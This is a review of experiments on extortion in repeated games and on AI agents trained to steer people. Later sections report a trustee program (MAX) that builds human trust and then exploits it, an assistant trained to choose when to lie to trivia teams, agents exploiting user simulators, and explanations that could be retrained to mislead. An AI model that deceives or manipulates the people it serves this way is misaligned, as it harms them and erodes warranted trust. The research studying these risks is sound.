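In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can take most of the gains from cooperation and still leave the other with no better reply than to cooperate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player can do this while remembering only the last round. Researchers have since programmed computers with such strategies and had them play against people. They set each program's probabilities of cooperating beforehand and kept them fixed during play, whereas some learning agents have arrived at extortion through training. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to extortion, and in particular whether they give in.

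### How one player can fix the split

A player who looks back only one round needs an opening move and four numbers, which are the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and call whatever a player earns above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, that player's surplus. Suppose a program is to end up with three times its partner's surplus. After each round, let

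d = (program's surplus) − 3 × (partner's surplus).

The value *d* is positive if the round put the program ahead of this target and negative if it put the program behind. The program cooperates in the next round with probability 1 + *d*/13 if it has just cooperated, or *d*/13 if it has just defected.

| Last round (program, partner) | Program's surplus | Partner's surplus | *d* | Probability of cooperating next |
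|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/13 = 0.692 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/13 = 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/13 = 0.538 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To see why this works, count each cooperative move as 1 and each defection as 0. On average, the program's next move differs from its last one by *d*/13. Over a long game these changes cannot keep adding up in one direction, because the moves never leave the range from 0 to 1. The average change therefore shrinks towards zero, and the average of *d* shrinks with it. In the long run,

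program's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (partner's average payoff − 1),

whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson reached this result by showing that a certain determinant is zero, so they named these zero-determinant strategies. They also proved that a partner with a longer memory gains no advantage from it. Even in a game of 60 rounds that the program opens by defecting, the expected average of *d* is at most 13/60, or about 0.2 points.

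Suppose the partner always cooperates, so that only the first and third rows of the table apply. If the program cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, then *x* = 0.692*x* + 0.538(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.636. Both players earn 3 in those rounds. In the others, the program earns 5 and the partner earns nothing, so the program averages 3.727 and the partner 1.909. Their surpluses are 2.727 and 0.909, a ratio of three to one. A partner who always defects gets 1, because the program never cooperates after a defection. The partner earns the most by always cooperating, but any gain for the partner gives the program a gain three times as large.

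An extortionate strategy fixes the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at a multiple of the partner's gain. Press and Dyson call this multiple, which is greater than 1, the extortion factor. A factor of exactly 1 can produce tit-for-tat. With a factor of 5, a fully cooperative partner gets 1.59 and the extortioner gets 3.94. As the factor grows, the partner's best payoff falls towards 1 and their incentive to cooperate disappears, which limits how large a factor is useful to the extortioner.

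Other zero-determinant strategies fix the partner's average score. For example, a player who cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 (in the order of the table) holds the partner to an average of exactly 2, whatever the partner does. Players cannot fix their own scores in this way.

A generous strategy sets the players' payoffs relative to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of 1. In the version matching the example above, the program falls short of 3 by three times as much as its partner does. It cooperates in the first round and whenever its partner cooperated in the previous round. After its partner defects, it cooperates 18.2 per cent of the time if it had cooperated itself and 36.4 per cent of the time if both had defected. Both players average 3 if the partner always cooperates, but if the partner always defects, the partner averages 2.23 and the program 0.69.

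*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) describes both kinds of strategy by a baseline and a slope. The baseline is the payoff the strategy would earn against a copy of itself, and the slope is the amount the partner gains for each point the player gains. Both examples have a slope of 1/3, but the baseline is 1 for the extortioner and 3 for the generous player.

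Press and Dyson thought that an extortioner's success would depend on how the partner reasons. A "naive" learner, who keeps adjusting towards higher earnings without considering that the other player might change too, should end up cooperating fully. This happened in all their simulations, though they did not prove that it always must. A partner who thinks the extortioner might relent can hold out for a better deal, much as in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But resistance achieves nothing if the extortioner's strategy is fixed, as it is for a program with fixed probabilities.

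### Sixty students and four programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. The students were told that they would play many rounds, but not how many or whether their opponent was a computer or another student. Two programs were extortionate and two were generous. The strong version of each type used a multiplier of 3, as in the examples above, and the mild version used 1.5.

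If the students had always cooperated, the strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents per round and the generous programs 30, but the actual results were very different. The cooperation rates for each program come from a later reanalysis by McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

| Program | Students | Rounds in which students cooperated | Program's earnings per round |
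|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 29.6% | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | 39.5% | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 14 | 64.8% | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 16 | 70.3% | 23.7 cents |

The extortioners beat every one of their partners. The generous programs earned less than their partners but over 18 per cent more than the extortioners. Overall, students cooperated with the extortioners in 34.2 per cent of rounds and with the generous programs in 67.7 per cent. They also earned much less against the extortioners. Students who faced the strong extortioner took home €17.65 on average, including €10 for turning up, compared with €26.78 for those who faced its generous counterpart.

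The gap in cooperation widened during the game. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten, while cooperation with the extortioners rose only from 30 to 40 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. In those last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 students facing a generous program.

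Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 per cent less often earned 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues describe this resistance as costly punishment, in which people pay to reduce someone else's earnings. The ratio of the program's loss to the student's, about 2.6 to 1, is close to those in experiments where people can explicitly pay to fine one another.

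Costly punishment of this kind is very hard to demonstrate when two people play each other, because the researcher does not know either player's strategy. Withholding cooperation from someone who always defects, for instance, is not costly, because it is the best reply. Here the researchers knew the program's probabilities and could show that defecting lost the students money. It is less certain that the students deliberately gave up money to punish the program, because they did not know those probabilities.

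### Fairness or too little time

The students may have withheld cooperation because they objected to an unequal split, or because 60 rounds were too few for them to discover that cooperation paid. Hilbe and colleagues favour the first explanation. They note that the extortionate and generous programs were equally complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating, so a shortage of time should have affected both groups. The gain from always cooperating rather than always defecting was slightly larger against the strong extortioner (9.1 cents per round) than against the strong generous program (7.7 cents). Yet McAvoy and colleagues found that students facing either program cooperated at the same rate in the first three rounds, 31.3 per cent, and finished at 33.3 per cent against the extortioner and 85.4 per cent against the generous program. In a questionnaire after the game, more than half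 of all participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

However, extortionate programs are harder to learn from than generous ones. After a mutual defection, the extortioner never cooperates until its partner does, so a student who copies the opponent's last move gets stuck in mutual defection. To escape, the student must cooperate alone and earn nothing instead of 10 cents, and even then the program responds with cooperation only 54 per cent of the time. The strong generous program resumes cooperation by itself after more than a third of mutual defections. Students played much like copiers, cooperating 81.1 per cent of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time otherwise. A habit of reciprocity could therefore produce at least part of the gap, even if no student compared their earnings with the opponent's.

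Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the effect of time directly. They had 256 students play either the strong extortioner or the strong generous program, for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds. They told half the students that their opponent was "a fixed computer program" and the other half only that it was fixed, which made eight groups of 32. Students had pen and paper to record every round. Once a game reached its minimum length, it had a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each round, so that nobody could plan for a known last round.

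| | Students knew it was a computer | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | No significant difference in earnings | Generous program earned more |
| **500 rounds** | Extortioner earned more | Generous program earned more |

In the long games with disclosure, the extortioner averaged 2.943 points per round and the generous program 2.263. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, the payoff for steady mutual cooperation, which no generous program can exceed. Students cooperated with the extortioner in 56 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent of the last 100, and the extortioner averaged 3.127 points in the last 60. Over the whole game, students cooperated about equally often with both programs, but the generous program earned less because it punished defections so lightly. Giving in was sensible for students assigned to the extortioner, but the relations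 that the programs enforce imply that these students averaged only about 1.65 points, compared with 2.75 for those assigned to the generous program.

More time alone did not make people give in. When students did not know that they were facing a computer, their cooperation with the extortioner fell over 500 rounds. Disclosure eliminated the difference in cooperation between the extortionate and generous programs only in the long games, although McAvoy and colleagues state the result without this qualification. In the 60-round games with disclosure, students still cooperated significantly more with the generous program. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Players must put up with many bad rounds to learn that cooperating with an extortioner raises their own payoff, and they may not be willing to do that for long enough if they think another person is cheating them.

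It is less clear why disclosure helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness and reciprocity from a machine. But disclosure may also have changed what students thought they could achieve. "A fixed computer program" suggests an opponent whose behaviour they cannot change, while "a fixed opponent" could just mean the same person throughout. According to Press and Dyson, someone who is sure that the other player cannot change has no reason to hold out, however unfair the split. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human with a fixed strategy. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling participants that a human opponent had committed to a strategy in advance and could not alter it.

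In the experiments by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, disclosure had the opposite effect: people cooperated less when they knew they were playing with bots. The two findings are compatible if people feel both less goodwill and less resentment toward a machine than toward a person. Disclosure would then hurt a cooperative bot and help an extortionate one.

People also seem to judge an extortioner's intentions by its moves and discount other signals. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, de Melo and Terada (2020) told 321 people recruited online that their opponent was human, then had them play 20 rounds against a script that used the same strong extortionate and generous probabilities. The opponent appeared as an animated face. The friendly version showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant, and the competitive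 version did the reverse. Participants cooperated far more with the generous script, and friendly expressions increased that cooperation further. With the extortionate script, the expressions made no detectable difference, and participants found its friendly expressions less genuine than the generous script's. The evidence that the expressions' effect depends on the strategy is fairly weak, because the test for this fell just short of significance.

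None of these programs could talk, which may matter a great deal. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed end, most of them against a chatbot built on GPT-5.2. Communication was the main determinant of cooperation with the AI, and a single exchange of messages was enough to have this effect. An extortioner that could explain its terms, or misdescribe them, might do better than a silent one.

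### When people do the extorting

A person who tries extortion may give up when the partner resists, or may never discover the strategy. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the strict definition requires an exact algebraic relation between a player's probabilities of cooperating. Experimenters cannot observe these probabilities in a person, so they look for signs of extortion: the partner earns more by cooperating, and the extortioner gains more from that cooperation than the partner does.

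Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds with the same cent payoffs as in the 2014 experiment. Some pairs played without a bonus. In other pairs, one randomly chosen student could win €10 by finishing at least 10 per cent ahead of the partner, and in the rest, either student could. Players cooperated in about 55 per cent of rounds without a bonus and 35 per cent with one. Becks and Milinski found generous play but no apparent extortioners in the games without a bonus, while 19 of the players who won the bonus showed signs of extortion.

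Partners of these players often defected in protest, but the extortioners responded to cooperation no more generously in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and those who alone could win the bonus became less generous. Excluding the bonus, the extortioners earned less than the generous players in the ordinary game, so extortion paid only because of the €10. When partners rated how much they would like to play with the same person again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all), they gave generous players an average of 2.0 and extortioners who alone could win the bonus 5.1. Becks and Milinski looked for extortion among players who had already come out ahead, so their evidence is stronger for the effect of the bonus than for the exact strategy that anyone used.

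Power over a partner can lead people to extort, as a bonus can. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group, the central player, played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two partners for 60 rounds. In 17 groups the partners were fixed. In another 29 groups, a fourth person waited, earning nothing, and after every ten rounds the central player could swap one of the partners for this person. The researchers classed central players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10 per cent less than their partners and the more cooperative partner earned more than the other one. By this test, there was one extortioner in the 17 groups without replacement and 13 in the 29 groups with it.

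These 13 players earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while central players with the same power who did not extort earned 22.1 cents. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the partners of non-extortioners. Few partners resisted, and those who did usually lost their place soon afterwards. Students had resisted the fixed programs by defecting in protest, but the threat of replacement made this tactic ineffective, since it hurt the extortioner only until the next swap. Even so, 16 of the 29 central players did not extort, and those who did earned less on average than the 30 cents they would have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

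Successful extortion also depends on what partners can observe. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a version of the trust game in which both players move at once. The trustee can extort by cooperating only some of the time, but often enough that trusting is still worthwhile for the investor. Participants met a new partner every round. Some investors saw only the trustee's previous move, and others saw how often the trustee had cooperated across all earlier rounds. When investors saw only the previous move, none of the 27 trustees averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. When investors saw the long-run record, 10 of 29 trustees exceeded that payoff while choosing their moves round by round, and 17 of 29 did when players submitted strategies for a computer to carry out.

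Without a record of past play, an investor who sees one defection cannot tell a trustee who cooperates three times in four from one who never cooperates. If investors overlook single defections, the trustee does best by always defecting, and if they punish every one, occasional defection is no longer profitable. A visible record lets investors tolerate some defection and withdraw when it exceeds a limit, so the trustee benefits from a reputation for cooperating just enough. Here, better information about a player's past, which usually protects partners, also allowed trustees to settle on a profitable rate of defection.

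### When both sides learn for themselves

An extortionate strategy can beat every partner and still do badly in a population. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen point out that two extortioners who meet get the payoff for mutual defection, because each waits for the other to cooperate first. In their evolutionary model, extortion can therefore last in very small populations, where beating one's direct opponent matters most, but not in large ones. Extortioners still help large populations move away from constant defection, because others get higher payoffs by cooperating with them, and generous strategies then take over.

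McAvoy and colleagues found a similar weakness in selfish learning. They simulated learners that played repeated games with memory-one strategies and occasionally considered small changes to those strategies. A selfish learner accepted a change only if it raised its own payoff. When two selfish learners played a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2, most pairs ended up defecting because neither learner could benefit by cooperating first. Only about 6 per cent of pairs reached mutual cooperation.

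They compared this with a rule that they call fairness-mediated team learning. A learner using this rule accepts a change sometimes because it raises the two players' combined payoff and sometimes because it narrows the gap between them. If the players' current payoffs are π₁ and π₂, the learner pursues the combined payoff with probability

ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / 2σ²),

and a narrower gap the rest of the time. The constant σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, the value that McAvoy and colleagues used for this game, the learner always pursues the combined payoff when earnings are equal, about 61 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.1, and only about 1 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.3.

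In simulations, one learner that pursued both fairness and a high combined payoff was enough to bring most pairs to cooperation, even when its partner was selfish and both had started by always defecting. Earnings are then equal but low, so the learner begins to cooperate occasionally at its own expense. Its concern for fairness moves it towards strategies that reward cooperation, rather than unconditional cooperation. Once cooperating earns the selfish partner more, the partner learns to cooperate too. The learner needs both aims. Selfish partners exploited a learner that pursued only the combined payoff, while a learner that pursued only fairness ended up with equal but low earnings.

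McAvoy and colleagues also ran each kind of learner against the two strong programs from the student experiment. The selfish learner came to cooperate with both, as an extortioner needs its partner to do. The fairness-minded learner, like the students, cooperated fully only with the generous program. This is good evidence that the students were not simply well-informed maximisers, but it does not rule out slow learning or habitual reciprocity, because the simulated learners could tell whether each change would improve their long-run result, which a student could not work out from 60 rounds of partly random play.

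Finally, McAvoy and colleagues had the learning rules compete in a population where more successful rules spread. The outcome depended on how long the learners had to adapt before their results counted. Selfish learners did better when there were fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise strategies. After about 60, the fairness-minded rule could spread from a small minority and drive selfish learning out. A selfish learner never earned less than a fairness-minded partner, but selfish learners did so badly against each other that the fairness-minded rule could still spread. This result held across the versions of the prisoner's dilemma that they simulated. Selfish learning could survive in some other games, mainly those in which two selfish learners already reached the highest combined payoff but divided it unequally.

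## An agent trained to win and then spend human trust

The extortionate programs in the previous section followed fixed probabilities, and people often refused to go along with them. A program that had learned how people respond could choose its moves to keep them cooperating for as long as that benefited it. It could hardly learn this from live games, since the two Q-learners in *Decoding trust* needed about a million rounds to settle. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, avoided this problem by training a trustee against a neural network that imitated human investors, then tested the trained trustee on new people.

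The trust game lasted ten rounds. A person always played the investor and a program always played the trustee. In each round the investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled sum.

### A stand-in for human investors

To record ordinary play, Dezfouli and colleagues first recruited 232 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them with a program that moved at random. The paper calls this program the investor, but people played the investor, so the program must have been the trustee. The supplement also links to a demonstration of the task "with random repayments", and it is the trustee who makes repayments.

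People generally invested more after the trustee had returned a larger share in the previous round. That is a sensible response to a trustee who might be trustworthy, although here one repayment did not predict the next. A trustee could also exploit this pattern.

The researchers next fitted a learner model, which is a model of human choices that stands in for people while an agent trains. Theirs was a recurrent neural network, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers summarising what it has read so far. After each round the network updated this state from the investor's last move and what came of it. It then gave a probability for each of five possible investments (0–4, 5–8, 9–12, 13–16 or 17–20 units). Fitting the network meant minimising

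L = −Σ log π(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the probability that the network gave to the investment a person actually made, and the sum runs over all people and rounds. A choice to which the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this total, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. The network for the trust game was tiny, with an internal state of only three numbers. Dezfouli and colleagues chose its size by repeatedly fitting networks to nine-tenths of the data and checking their predictions on the rest.

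The researchers then trained the trustee by deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of values in ordinary Q-learning with a neural network. A table would not work because the learner model's internal state can take infinitely many values. The trustee's network received that state, the learner model's predicted probabilities, the latest investment and the round number, and it estimated the value of each of the five possible repayments. The learner model stayed fixed during this training. The researchers tried 18 combinations of training settings, for up to a million iterations each, and scored the resulting trustees over 15,000 simulated games.

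In the final step, a new person replaced the learner model as investor. The learner model no longer chose investments, but it kept running in the background and updated its internal state from the person's moves. The trustee used that state to choose each repayment. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, described a machine that gained insights from participants' responses and then targeted their vulnerabilities. This is slightly misleading, because the trustee had finished training before it played these participants. It adapted to each person only in that its fixed policy gave different repayments after different histories of play.

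### Two rewards for the same trustee

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee, MAX, to earn as much as possible and another, FAIR, to make the two players' earnings equal. MAX's reward each round was the amount it kept, which was three times the investment minus the repayment. FAIR received no reward until round ten, when its reward was the negative of the gap between the two players' total earnings, so the highest possible reward was zero.

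If the investor sends *I* units and the trustee returns a share *r* of the tripled sum, the round leaves them with

investor: 20 − *I* + 3*Ir*

trustee: 3*I*(1 − *r*).

With an investment of 10, the investor keeps 10 and the trustee receives 30. The five possible repayments then give these earnings.

| Share returned | Investor earns | Trustee earns | Trustee's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 | 20 |
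| 25% | 17.5 | 22.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 | −10 |
| 75% | 32.5 | 7.5 | −25 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | −40 |

Earnings are equal when 10 + 30*r* = 30 − 30*r*, where *r* is the fraction returned. This gives *r* = 1/3 and 20 units each. FAIR could not return exactly a third, but its reward depended only on totals over the whole game. Returning 25 per cent in two such rounds and 50 per cent in another gives it leads of 5, 5 and −10 units, which cancel. Dezfouli and colleagues report that FAIR returned around 30 per cent of investments of about this size.

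For other investments, the equalising share is 2/3 − 10/(3*I*). It is a half when the investor sends all 20 units and zero when the investor sends 5. An investor who sends less than 5 finishes the round ahead even if the trustee keeps everything. For example, an investor who sends 4 still holds 16, while the trustee can get at most 12. FAIR therefore could not balance the totals until people invested more.

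### Generous early, then less, then nothing

MAX played 209 people and FAIR played 155. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee, and the gap between the players' totals was smallest with FAIR. MAX began with high repayments and then cut them sharply. It returned nothing in the last round, as any selfish trustee would. FAIR repaid more overall, and people invested more with it as the game went on.

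MAX's repayments also depended on how much the person had just invested. In early rounds it returned the largest shares, up to 75 per cent, when investments were very low (about a fifth of the 20 units). This may be because the trustee gives up less by returning a large share of a small investment, and a small investment has the most room to grow. If an investor sends 4 units, the trustee receives 12 and returns 9 of them at 75 per cent. If this persuades the investor to send 12 in the next round instead of 4, the trustee will receive 36 instead of 12, a gain of 24 before any further repayment. If the investor sends all 20, the trustee returns 45 at the same rate, and the next investment cannot be any higher.

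This dependence on the investment is some evidence that MAX's generosity was more than a habit of the early rounds. MAX was more generous to investors who still needed persuading, as one would expect if it repaid to influence them. The behavioural test of intention from the first section provides stronger evidence. If future investments had been guaranteed, MAX would have earned more by returning nothing from the start, so its only reason to repay was to secure later investment.

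Whether MAX deceived an investor depends on what that investor expected. An investor who put in a lot because they thought the repayments would continue had a false belief that benefited the trustee. One who foresaw the cut and tried to stop investing just before it was using much the same strategy as MAX. It is hard to tell these two people apart from their investments alone, and Dezfouli and colleagues do not report what they told participants about the trustee. That omission matters because people in the experiments on disclosure played differently when they knew their partner was a program.

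When people invested little, FAIR, like MAX, made high repayments in the first rounds to build trust. It made repayments proportional to investments only later. A cautious investor who received 75 per cent back in round two could not have known whether the trustee would go on to share the proceeds or keep them. Both programs covertly steered people towards an outcome that their reward favoured, so both meet the working definition of manipulation, even though people gained from FAIR.

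Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) found the same pattern in an older study of the ten-round game, *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*. Their simulated players did not learn from data but planned ahead using explicit beliefs about how much the other player disliked unequal outcomes. Trustees who reasoned about the investor's beliefs returned more than an equal split at first, which the researchers call coaxing, and some then exploited the investor. Exploitation worked best for trustees planning seven rounds ahead, while those planning only two rounds ahead exploited too early and built up much less trust. Early generosity followed by exploitation therefore does not depend on deep Q-learning. It can also arise when a trustee has a mild concern for its own profit, a model of the investor and a long enough planning horizon.

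Hula and colleagues also found that investors could partly protect themselves. An investor who judged the trustee only by its moves was completely deceived by the coaxing. One who also considered that the trustee might be trying to influence them began to cut investments soon after it turned greedy. But this more sophisticated investor lost the advantage if they planned only two rounds ahead, and a far-sighted trustee then exploited them for nearly the whole game.

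MAX's gains from this strategy are easy to overestimate. In simulated games against the learner model, it earned roughly 260 to 300 units, depending on the training settings, and it earned slightly less with real people. A trustee who received every unit and returned nothing would earn 600. If the investor sent everything in every round and the trustee always returned half, each would earn 300. MAX took advantage of people who invested cautiously, but it earned no more than an honest trustee would have earned from an investor who trusted it completely.

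### How much rests on the learner model

MAX learned its strategy by playing with a three-number model of a person. Agents trained this way can learn to exploit the model's errors, and this risk grows as their play departs from the play in the original data.

If the random trustee chose each of the five repayments equally often, the chance that it opened with four repayments of at least 75 per cent was (2/5)⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, so around six of the 232 people would have seen such an opening. Probably none of them also saw it return no more than 25 per cent in all six remaining rounds. The learner model therefore had to extrapolate well beyond its training data to predict how people would respond to a trustee that built up trust and then stopped being generous. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which statisticians call covariate shift, and they kept their networks small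 partly to limit it.

Later work on chatbots trained with simulated users illustrates the risk. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) proves an upper limit on how far an agent's results with real users can differ from its results in simulation. The limit grows in proportion to *H*²δ, where *H* is the number of turns and δ measures how far the simulated user departs from a real one at each turn. Doubling the number of turns therefore quadruples the limit, because an early wrong prediction also leads the agent into later situations that would not have arisen with a real person. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a case of this, which it calls "user-simulator hacking". Its agents trained with a nearly deterministic language model playing the user. As training continued, their scores with a different model in that role rose and then fell, while their scores with the original model showed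 no such decline. Making the simulated user more varied largely prevented the problem. Neither result involved real users, but the mechanism applies equally to a simulated investor.

The test on new people is the best evidence against this worry for the ten-round trust game. MAX and FAIR both moved people in the intended direction, and their results fell only slightly short of those in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may partly reflect differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who took the test. Any agent selected for its score against an imperfect model should also do somewhat worse with real people.

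A second experiment shows more clearly how much the choice of learner model matters. People chose between two squares 100 times, earning a cent whenever the chosen square held a reward. The program tried to make people prefer one square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could choose when. After training against a model of 484 earlier participants, it led 157 new people to choose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone with no preference. One of its tactics was to assign the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose it.

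This program achieved 76.4 per cent against its own learner model but only 55.2 per cent against a simulated Q-learner. A program trained on the Q-learner achieved 73.4 per cent against it but only 58.1 per cent against the model of people. Each had learned the weaknesses of one kind of learner, and what it learned hardly helped against the other. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, has since proposed a way to audit reward schedules for this kind of steering.

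Training may not have been necessary for this task. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-designed algorithm entered in a public competition that used the same task. The algorithm placed the target option's rewards in an easily noticed pattern, and interrupted the pattern whenever the person tried the other option. The 262 participants chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, practically the same as with the trained program, although the two samples are not strictly comparable. The competition's organisers, however, conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that schedules designed with quantitative models of choice shaped behaviour most successfully. The two conclusions may rest on different sets of entries, since some schedules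 were fixed in advance and others responded to the participant.

No similar comparison exists for MAX. Dezfouli and colleagues compared it only with a random trustee and with FAIR, neither of which was designed to make money. A selfish person might have earned as much, as might a simple rule such as returning half until round six and nothing afterwards. The experiment does not show that MAX is unusually good at exploiting trust, but it does show that a program can learn to do so from records of ordinary play, without being told how.

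The stakes were also very small. Participants received 40 cents for taking part and one cent per unit earned. Never investing would have earned them $2.00 from the game, and investing everything with a trustee who always returned half would have earned them $3.00. Losing a whole investment in the last round cost at most 20 cents. People may well guard larger sums more carefully, and they might recognise the pattern the second time. CSIRO quoted Dezfouli as calling the research "theoretical" and its implications "potentially quite staggering", but the evidence fits the first description better.

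### An assistant that chose when to lie

MAX could influence people only through repayments, but an assistant that gives advice can also mislead them about facts. It faces a similar trade-off, because every wrong answer people notice makes them less likely to believe its next answer. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning to Lie* with 25 teams of three university students, who played 25 rounds of trivia in person with an AI assistant.

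The students did not know that the assistant was working against them. In each round they chose a difficulty level and answered the question individually, then saw the assistant's answer and discussed the options. Each student divided a fixed number of points among the four team members, including the assistant, according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points its members had given to anyone who was right, and the correct answer then appeared.

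For the first ten rounds the agent gave correct answers 75 per cent of the time. This probably made it the best player in most teams, since students averaged 63 per cent on easy questions and 35 per cent on hard ones. In each of the remaining 15 rounds it decided whether to lie. It always told the truth when all three students were right and always gave a wrong answer when all three were wrong, so it made real decisions only when the team was divided. The researchers had it lie by backing the student with the best record so far, provided that this student was wrong in that round.

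The assistant decided when to lie by predicting how each answer would affect the students' trust and planning ahead. Musaffar and colleagues tried two models of trust. One, adapted from psychology, counted successes and failures and gave each a weight. If both weights are 1, a teammate with seven right answers and three wrong ones gets a trust score of (1 + 7)/(2 + 10), or 0.67, and one more mistake lowers it to 0.62. The scores are then rescaled so that each student's trust adds up to 1. The other model was a small neural network that learned from earlier teams' choices and used performance over the last five rounds. The assistant planned to the end of the game with the psychological model and five rounds ahead with the neural network.

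The 13 teams whose assistant used the neural network scored significantly less per round once the lying began. They also did significantly worse than the 12 teams whose assistant used the psychological model. Scores in those 12 teams fell too, but that drop could have been due to chance. The neural network had been better at predicting how students would distribute their points, so more accurate predictions of trust seem to have made the lying more harmful.

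As the errors mounted, students gave fewer points to the assistant's answers, especially when it used the neural network. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent the damage. The teams did not learn to rely more on their best player, perhaps because the assistant often agreed with that player when both were wrong.

Every team played the honest rounds first, and no team had an assistant that made the same number of mistakes at random, so the results show that a lying assistant can harm a team but not how much the timing of the lies added to the harm. Musaffar and colleagues also gave records of the games to several language models and asked them to distribute the points. The models' scores fell significantly during the attack too. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the students over the whole game but was one of the two models that the attack hurt most.

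### Steering a teammate towards a shared goal

Predicting how people will respond is equally useful for helping them do well. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, used almost the same method as Dezfouli and colleagues to help people judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. They collected about 21,000 of these judgements, each made with the help of a short explanation from a language model, and fitted a model to predict people's decisions. They then trained a language model to write explanations that the fitted model predicted would lead people to answer correctly.

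People who read the original explanations had been right 51.3 per cent of the time. In a new randomised experiment, people who read the trained model's explanations were right 63.8 per cent of the time, at least 8 percentage points more than those who read explanations from other methods. The model's training reward was the logarithm of the predicted probability that the reader would choose the correct answer. If a designer replaced the correct answer in that formula with the answer that suited a sponsor, the same training would produce misleading explanations.

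Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied teammates who interact many times during a task. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and score by cooking and delivering soups. Their agent had no learner model to practise on. It learned through offline reinforcement learning, which means it trained only on a fixed set of recordings, in this case of people playing with other people. Their method lowers the estimated value of actions unlike those in the recordings, which discourages the agent from relying on guesses about situations it has no data for.

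The recordings contained no examples of the influence that the agent later used. The agent learned it by combining separate events. In some games a player picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and in others a player noticed a plate nearby, picked it up and served the soup. Q-learning gives a high value to having a plate within the partner's reach, because reward tends to follow, and later updates carry this value back to putting the plate there.

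Hong and colleagues tested the agent with ten people. In one version of the game, soups counted double if the human delivered them. The agent put a plate near its partner and went to fetch more ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to plate the soup. The agent earned more in these games than agents that imitated the recorded players or one that had practised with other programs.

In a second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes counted double, and a partner who did not know this might well use onions. The agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. It stood in the way when the partner seemed to be heading for the onions, and went back to its own work once they turned towards the tomatoes. Pairs scored far more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. The researchers take this as a sign that people had changed how they played, but it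 is weak evidence because any pair needs time to cook its first soup. A more convincing comparison is that the agent did no better than the alternatives when its partner was a program that always chose onions and could not change, so its advantage with people must have come largely from how they responded to it.

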